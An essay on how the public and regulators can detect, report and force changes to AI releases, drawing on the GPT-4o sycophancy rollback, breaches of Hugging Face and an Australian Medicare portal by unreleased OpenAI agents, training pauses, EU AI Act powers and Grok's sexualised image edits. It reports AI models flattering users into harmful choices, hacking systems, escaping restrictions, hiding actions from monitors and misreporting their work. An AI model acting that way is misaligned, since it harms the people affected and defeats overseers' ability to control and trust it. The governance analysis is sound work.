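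Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the split test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not told them to look for. The company also had no pre-launch test for flattery, although avoiding it is part of its own Model Spec and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

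The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples on Twitter and Reddit in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. Some had come across the fault in ordinary use, while others had provoked it with absurd or alarming prompts. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from its own monitoring and users' feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

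This is one of the better pieces of evidence for iterative deployment. Wide use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company reversed the change within days and explained its mistake in unusual detail. But the split test also involved real use, and its results wrongly favored the change. Only the testers gave a useful warning before the launch. If OpenAI had asked them to look for flattery, or had asked a few hundred volunteers and their families to discuss long conversations with the model, it might well have found the problem without a general release. Ratings are a poor way to detect flattery because a person who enjoys being flattered will press thumbs-up, and a sister who sees him stop taking his medicine can't rate the model's responses.

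OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes gave few details. Users therefore learned of the experiment by noticing its effects. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when its metrics looked good, to consider an extra test phase for volunteers, and to explain the known limits of each update. Sabel and Simon would recognise the post-mortem as root-cause analysis, since OpenAI looked for a flaw in its procedure and not just in the model. But OpenAI carried it out alone and decided what to publish.

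The case was also unusually easy to notice because the fault affected nearly everyone and examples of it were funny or shocking enough to spread. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts served as a crude tally of complaints, which made the company act. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the update, so withdrawing it could not solve them. They came out as separate personal stories, which Dai and colleagues think are less persuasive than a wave of identical complaints. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Outsiders could not have produced this figure and cannot check it without access to the conversations.

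### How two breaches became known

The public saw the flattering update go wrong. When a system fails out of public view, outsiders may have to wait for the developer to tell them. In 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
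| When it happened | 18 June | July |
| When OpenAI had signs of trouble | It recorded the breach by 12 August | Staff saw warning signs from late May |
| How the victim found out | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | It detected the intrusion itself |
| When the public found out | 23 September, from the prime minister | Mid-July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| When a fuller account appeared | 23 November, in documents released to parliament | 26 August, in reports by OpenAI and outside investigators |

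OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. About four weeks later, it told the Australian government by emailing an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day. The agent had read non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

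Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company deserves some credit for sending it, but an affected government should not have to rely on a company's willingness to disclose a breach.

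The government was also slow to tell the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agency's head of information security told a ministerial adviser that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke about the breach thirteen days after the email and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, called the way OpenAI had reported it "unacceptable". Australians can follow the officials' side because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the records and the government then released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Nobody has a similar power to make OpenAI publish its internal messages, though US prosecutors can demand some of them.

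Hugging Face was better placed, because it knew that something had broken in. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion the week before it learned that OpenAI was responsible. Other AI executives then pressed OpenAI for details, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report came five weeks after the admission and contained some damaging facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. After an alert on 27 June, staff had decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

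### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI also published an outside investigation that day, but it had chosen the investigators. It invited two members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The company first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days.

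The investigators also saw only part of the affair, which lasted about two months. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the period investigated as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the first signs in May. The investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

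The team had only six days to examine more than 1,000 very long transcripts. It worked until ten at night and used AI models to read most of the material, although those models often accepted the rogue agents' account of events. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until its last day in the offices. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the investigation had covered a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considered the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems more serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

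The investigation still gave the public a 91-page account that it would not otherwise have had, and OpenAI supported its publication. But METR had asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators wrote in a footnote that their work depends on strong working relationships with companies. This gives them a reason to avoid offending the companies, even if it didn't soften anything in this report. A government investigator who could enter without an invitation would not have that incentive.

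OpenAI has since changed its practice. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions, along with reports on six such cases. Employees flag an incident, and the company's senior safety staff decide whether to look further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company warned that the six reports do not show how common such behaviour is. It had admitted some earlier incidents only after others reported them, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, it lets each organisation decide whether to be named and publishes a general account if the organisation declines.

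That choice is fair to a small firm that does not want to advertise a weakness in its systems, but less suitable for a public body. If a tax office's systems were breached, taxpayers would have an interest in knowing, whatever the office preferred.

### What the law requires

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and in Singapore it declined to commit to a deadline before the government set one. Some governments already have rules.

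Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. The duty may therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI attributes mainly to an internal research model that was never placed on the market (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). This gap matters because companies test their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

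Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents that qualify involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control also qualify. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, since no one was hurt.

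New York's RAISE Act gives developers a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Little of this information reaches the public directly. European developers report to the AI Office, not to the people affected. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. But it requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which makes a basic form of system card compulsory. Officials have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as an unfixed security flaw, but only until the flaw is fixed. A law could require the full report to be published after, say, 90 days unless the regulator gave a reason for a longer delay.

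None of these duties covers slow harms. If a developer found in its logs that heavy use made teenagers lonelier, it would not normally have to report this under any of the three laws, because no single event would count as an incident.

### Two uses for what the public notices

People who live with a system often notice things that no law requires a company to report. Developers already ask for some of this knowledge, for example in public red-teaming, where volunteers try to make a model misbehave. Researchers studied such events in 2023 and 2024, interviewed 28 people involved, and found that organisers usually had two roles for public feedback in mind.

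Engineers use instrumental feedback to improve the system. They reduce what people report to a usable form, such as a set of test questions or the rate at which a model breaks its rules. For example, an online contest called Adversarial Nibbler collected prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures.

Deliberative feedback starts with a single bad answer and widens into a public discussion of what people want from the technology and who should control it. Its purpose is oversight, whether or not the model improves. At a February 2024 event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants looked for faults in AI systems and explored how they might be used in Black communities. The better-known event at the DEF CON security conference in 2023 mixed the two.

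Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her and gets a wrong answer. If she presses thumbs-down, the company may use her rating to improve the next version. If she takes the answer to a tenants' meeting and finds that others received similar ones, the tenants can discuss whether a chatbot should advise on evictions and bring their conclusion to the city council. The researchers think both kinds of feedback are necessary, and they are right, since the tenants want correct answers as well as a say in whether chatbots give this advice. But developers have mostly collected the first kind, as OpenAI did in its survey on the Model Spec, where people ranked answers individually.

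One industry practitioner complained to the researchers that outsiders cannot tell how ratings affect a model's later training. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is a rare exception.

Some volunteers worried instead that companies mainly wanted their data and the good publicity. The researchers also found no legal protection in the United States for people who test models on their own initiative and in good faith, so a company can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service.

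### Adding up individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic way to use what people notice, called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns, and act when a pattern met some condition. Those affected can include people who don't use the system, such as a user's family or the patients of a doctor who dictates notes to it. The researchers knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

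Their main precedent is the US system for reporting side effects after vaccination. A single report proves little because people fall ill for many reasons, so officials look for side effects that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have identified this group sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

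The researchers contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaints, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or legislation that followed from such patterns. Most incident databases for AI have the same weakness.

Counting reports is harder than it looks, because the number depends on two things:

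Reports = people harmed × share of them who report it

If a newspaper story doubles the share of harmed people who report, the number of reports doubles even though no more people have been harmed. Comparing groups can help. Suppose two groups have ten million users each, and one files 2,000 reports of dangerous medical advice while the other files 500. If we can reasonably assume that members of the first group are at most twice as likely to report a harm, they must suffer harm at least twice as often. Dai has used assumptions of this kind in a method for detecting unfair treatment by lending algorithms. The result is only as reliable as the assumption, but the assumption is stated openly, so others can dispute it.

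The choice of administrator matters just as much. A developer could compare the reports with its logs and change the model at once, but it could also ignore them. An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, would be harder to ignore but would know little beyond what people told it. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, ran into this difficulty in 2020 and 2021, when volunteers used its browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of those videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were affected most. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. The FairFare project had more success with pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who used the results to organise and to win changes in the law.

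For AI, a sensible arrangement would have a public body run the reporting scheme and require the developer to use its logs to answer questions when a pattern appears. California already has a small part of this. State law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents, though few people are likely to witness one.

Dai and colleagues also defend their proposal on democratic grounds. They argue that most work on democratic AI concentrates on public input before release, which they compare to voting for a government once. Citizens, they say, must also be able to object while a government is in office and to withdraw their consent. Their proposal gives the public less power than this analogy implies, because reports can show that many people object, but someone with power over the developer must then act on the objection.

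The scheme would also miss people who do not know that a system has affected them, such as a young translator who never learns that the agencies turning her down now use a chatbot.

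## Who can change or stop a release

Reports of harm lead to change only when someone with power over the system acts on them. Developers have revised their systems and policies several times since 2025, and public bodies have begun to intervene too. In each case, it matters what triggered the revision, who decided, what reasons they published, whether the people affected had standing, and whether the decision bound anyone afterwards. Standing here means a right to be heard that the decision-maker cannot ignore, like that of a party to a lawsuit.

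### The model that came back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. That April, the company had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed its decision on GPT-4o within 24 hours after overwhelming requests from paying customers, many of whom had grown attached to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back. Altman promised them plenty of notice before any later removal.

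On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company explained that subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm or enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

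No company can keep every old model running, and a fall in use is a sensible reason to retire one, but the 0.1% figure may understate demand for GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if it counted all users, most of them could not have chosen it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. OpenAI retired the replacement, GPT-5.1, on 11 March, less than four weeks after it retired GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

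The August 2025 protest is the clearest case of users changing a release. They had influence because they were paying customers, but they had no right to a hearing, and the decision they won did not restrict OpenAI's next one. People with the opposite complaint, such as someone who believed that long conversations with GPT-4o were feeding a brother's delusions, had even less influence because they had no subscription to cancel.

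### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses affected training and internal use more than products already on sale, but these stages determine which systems the company can release. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how staff found a model getting around its restrictions, stopped using it, wrote new tests based on its failures and then restored limited access. The company presented this as a success for iterative deployment. It is good evidence for a small, closely watched trial among employees, which is very different from a general release.

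The break-in at Hugging Face that month led to a larger halt. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early signs that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking skills. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run. The announcement described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the public heard about it only afterwards.

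OpenAI also published a fairly concrete rule for stopping work. If its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the software alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which is a substantial amount for a company to commit voluntarily.

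OpenAI appears to have learned from the incident. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and planted tempting targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Although such a test can't rule out new kinds of failure, it can show whether the company has fixed a known one.

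On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that its safeguards were good enough for release under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results. Two weeks earlier it had written that it needed "a broader approach" than the framework provided. It added stricter controls before the announcement, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether they were sufficient.

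The pause did not bind other developers. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down.

OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), it did so a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

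OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access for training. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

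A company should be able to stop a dangerous training run without asking anyone, because consultation would waste time, but that reason doesn't apply to restarting one. OpenAI had days to prepare for its restart, so an outside body could have checked the repairs before allowing it. The details could have stayed confidential until the flaws were fixed.

### A cancelled release and a replacement

At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had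 done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

This decision counts in OpenAI's favour. It dropped a planned product because of faults that would have annoyed some customers and endangered others, and it told the public what kind of faults they were. In the April 2025 case, by contrast, it had launched an update despite its testers' unease.

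But the gap lasted less than two months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI published a document citing the pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 as examples of its safety requirements at work. To judge whether the cancellation had served its purpose, outsiders would need results from the same tests on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, preferably from someone other than OpenAI.

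### Decisions since November

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, and promised to wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. Smaller research projects continued. The delay was voluntary, and any extension would be too, because earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause.

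Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, though he had recommended 60 to 90 days. Two weeks gives staff a chance to notice gross misbehaviour but leaves outsiders little time to test a model and publish what they find.

| Revision | Trigger | Who decided | Published reasons | Standing for those affected | Binding later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
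| GPT-4o restored, August 2025 | Protests by paying customers | OpenAI | Customers needed time and liked its warmth | None, though subscribers had influence | No, OpenAI retired it in February 2026 |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | Newer models and low use | OpenAI | Improvements were in place; 0.1% of users chose it daily | None | No |
| Training pause announced in August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking skills | OpenAI | A detailed account of new safeguards | None | Only through OpenAI's internal rules |
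| Training pause, September 2026 | Agents' unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI | A short statement, then a fuller account in October | None | Only through OpenAI's internal rules |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Failed tests and researchers' concerns | OpenAI | Poor respect for limits and poor reporting to users | None | No, OpenAI released a successor in November |
| Pretraining delay, November 2026 | A wish for stronger safeguards | Anthropic | An essay by its chief executive | None | No, Anthropic will decide in January |

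Outsiders caused only one of these revisions, and it concerned a chatbot's personality. On the more dangerous questions, companies responded to tests, to their own staff and to incidents that might have damaged them. They have clearly become better at stopping releases, but they have not given anyone else the right to make them do so.

Future decisions may be harder for the public to see. According to Exame, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and employees said that some unreleased models might never reach the public. Options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories and no longer training more advanced ones. Keeping models inside could be safer in the short term. But OpenAI justifies release by the danger of powerful systems that the world never sees, and models kept inside would be such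 systems unless outsiders could inspect them.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements allowing Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This access is far better than six days in OpenAI's offices, but the assessors' role is to investigate and report, and OpenAI still decides whether to continue a run that METR concludes is unsafe.

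### What public bodies can order

Governments can force a change. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Customers lost a service overnight without any say, just as they might when a company makes the decision itself. A government order is democratic only if the people affected can find out the reasons for it and challenge it.

California has taken a slower route with its lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI disputes the allegations. A lawsuit makes both sides give reasons in public and can end in an order the company must obey. But it deals with harm already done, and the people harmed take part mainly through the attorney general.

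The European Commission has the widest powers over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

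Before ordering a measure, the AI Office can open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This could solve the main problem with the voluntary pauses, which is that companies can rewrite their own promises, as OpenAI can with its rule about stopping after 30 minutes of doubt.

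The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and a developer can challenge them in the EU's courts. Others have weaker rights. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a risk. A teacher or a translator can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission can act against the model. The rules for the most capable models, like OpenAI's own thresholds, concern large-scale risks such as attacks on infrastructure, not the slow loss of junior translators' jobs.

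These powers also played no visible part in the summer's decisions. OpenAI published its accounts of its August pause and its preparations to release Astra after the powers took effect, and they mention no request from the Commission. Under the Act, officials can stop a release, but a developer does not need their permission to begin one.

### Grok's sexualised images

The strongest public intervention so far concerned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. People had used it to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures.

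| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI releases Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content |
| Late December 2025 | X makes it easy to edit posted photographs with Grok, and sexualised pictures of real people spread widely |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits image-making through Grok's replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows |
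| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | X says Grok will stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under its law on online platforms |
| 2 December 2026 | An EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, starts to apply |

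Public anger triggered the first revision, and X chose what to change. It restricted the tool to subscribers, which was a poor answer because they could still abuse it. The British prime minister's office complained that X had simply made unlawful images a premium service. X made the more serious change five days later, after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had begun its investigation. We can't tell how much each of these contributed, but X had left the subscriber version in place until then.

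Most of the women in these pictures had not asked Grok for anything. They or a friend had posted a photograph, and someone else's use of the product harmed them, which makes them a public in Dewey's sense. They had somewhere to turn because legislatures had already made such harm a matter for police, regulators and courts. The EU ban goes further than any of the companies' revisions because it applies to every developer in the European market, including those not involved in the scandal.

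The legislation came about eleven months after the images began to spread, which is quick for a new law but very slow for a woman whose picture was on millions of screens by the next morning. Blocking the whole service was much faster, but it also cut off people who used Grok harmlessly. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks. A regulator that could suspend one function, such as editing photographs of strangers, would have needed neither a national block nor a new law.

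The warning signs were also easy to see. The "spicy" setting was months old, and people had been making fake nude pictures with other tools for years. A group that included women's organisations could have cited this use as a reason to delay releasing the editing feature.

### Is the Model Spec a rolling rule?

OpenAI's Model Spec looks experimentalist in that the company has published dated versions since 2024, which readers can compare, and has changed some passages after asking the public. But under a rolling rule, reviews of individual departures from the rule can also lead to changes.

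Suppose the Spec told a chatbot to refer anyone who asks about eviction to a lawyer. An adviser at a tenants' charity finds that her clients cannot afford one and miss the appeal deadline. Under a rolling rule, she could set up the charity's chatbot to explain the deadline, then report the change and her reasons. Lawyers, landlords and other advisers would examine what happened to the clients. They would rewrite the rule for everyone if the explanations had helped, and she would have to stop if the explanations had misled people.

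Under OpenAI's system, a user can complain, rate an answer or change her own instructions as far as the Model Spec allows. Staff may notice a pattern and revise the Spec, but they need not review her case, answer her or let outsiders vote on the change. A chatbot applies the Spec in so many conversations that nobody could review every departure from it, but reviewers could take a sample or concentrate on groups of similar complaints.

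In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes arrangements that would bring the Spec closer to this model. He wants public rulebooks with stable records of changes and plainly stated reasons for them. He also wants impartial review, with published deadlines, access for the reviewers, and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual result. OpenAI does much of this publishing but has no comparable review, since the people who wrote the rule also judge objections to it.

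Abiri argues that a model can behave well without the public accepting that its maker had the right to set the rules. He thinks better procedures can make a private company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot make them the decisions of a political community. For example, Meta's Oversight Board can explain how Meta should apply its rules on speech, but not why Meta should have so much power over speech.

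Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, explain why surveys of users cannot fill this gap. Surveys find the most popular answer, so they may miss a threat that falls mainly on a small group. Discussion groups treat minorities better, but a company can keep awkward subjects off the agenda and decide which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor therefore want people to be able to challenge a company from outside its own consultations. This requires groups that can organise, a separation between those who make decisions and those who check them, and information from sources besides the company.

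They admit that official channels can tame opposition, and that some protests work better outside them. Not every rule needs the same process. OpenAI should be able to change how its chatbot formats a list of ingredients without consulting landlords and tenants. The case for outside review is strongest where a rule affects people who cannot change it themselves, such as the tenants.

### Do users revise by leaving?

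Defenders of the current arrangement can answer that the market already gives people a say. Anyone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini, and a company that loses customers has to improve or shrink. On this view, a subscription is like a vote that people can withdraw every month, much more often than they can vote for a legislature.

Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day, faster than any regulator could have acted, and later models included some of what its users wanted. Companies that sell to banks and hospitals also have a reason to prevent failures that would scare those customers away.

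The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Exit shows managers that something is wrong but seldom what it is. OpenAI sees the same cancellation whether a mother leaves because ChatGPT wrote her son's essays or a man leaves because it was too expensive. GPT-4o's users got what they wanted because they complained, and the threat of their leaving made the company listen.

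User growth can hide even a large boycott. In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT gained an average of more than 3 million weekly users a day. If a million people had left in protest, growth at that rate would have replaced them in about seven hours.

Customer demand can also be misleading. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style, which was part of what customers paid to get back. Their demand showed that they enjoyed the model's manner, but it didn't measure the model's effect on the people around them. Grok's case is worse because the people who wanted the editing tool were the ones abusing it, and any who subscribed for that purpose would have counted as satisfied customers.

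Investors also put pressure on developers. UNN attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended to pressure to release models quickly and keep up with rivals. A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that does not, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed about pausing in August.

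Exit also leaves out most of the people whose interests are hardest to protect. The teacher, the translator and the woman in the photograph are not customers, and employees often cannot refuse a system that their employer has bought. Free users can leave, but the developer loses no subscription revenue when they do. Switching developers doesn't help someone who objects to a practice that all of them share, such as releasing a new model every few months.

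Amodei, whose company has done extremely well in this market, doesn't think the market can do the job. He argues that voluntary measures are insufficient and that only a law can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He proposes that American companies assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the model, and a regulator could ban its release if it proved too dangerous. The woman in the photograph would still depend on the regulator to count her injury as a danger.

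## When a release can no longer be undone

The power to ban a model is of little use if a country can no longer manage without that model. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The social control of technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change or stop it, but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase from his book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

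In this control dilemma, delay favours those who want to keep a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives one reason. The benefits usually come quickly and go to particular people, while the harms come late and fall on many. A technology therefore gains defenders before the people it harms know they have anything to object to. A student saves an evening's work the first time a chatbot writes his essay, but his teachers may need years to find out whether his class writes worse.

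### Small steps as the way out

Van de Poel discusses two ways developers and governments can respond to the dilemma. They can try harder to predict a technology's effects, though some surprises will remain, or they can introduce it gradually, watch what happens and improve it as they go. He favours gradual introduction, and OpenAI defends iterative deployment for much the same reasons.

Small steps help only if people can still act on what they learn. Collingridge used the term control cost for the cost of putting a mistaken decision right, and a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of proving harmful. It is worth 100 to society if it works well, and it costs 300 if it is harmful and stays in use. On average, releasing it for good is worth:

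0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

Now suppose that a gradual release would reveal the harm after it had cost 20, and that withdrawing the system would cost another 30. The average value rises:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × (20 + 30) = 70

If withdrawal cost 280 instead of 30, the value would fall back to 20, and people would gain nothing from having discovered the harm.

Collingridge looked for signs that a technology would be expensive to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers has few of these features, since the developer can replace the model overnight, but the data centres it runs in have all of them.

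He also thought that learning by trial and error requires groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups could influence the decision.

### Users, workplaces and schools

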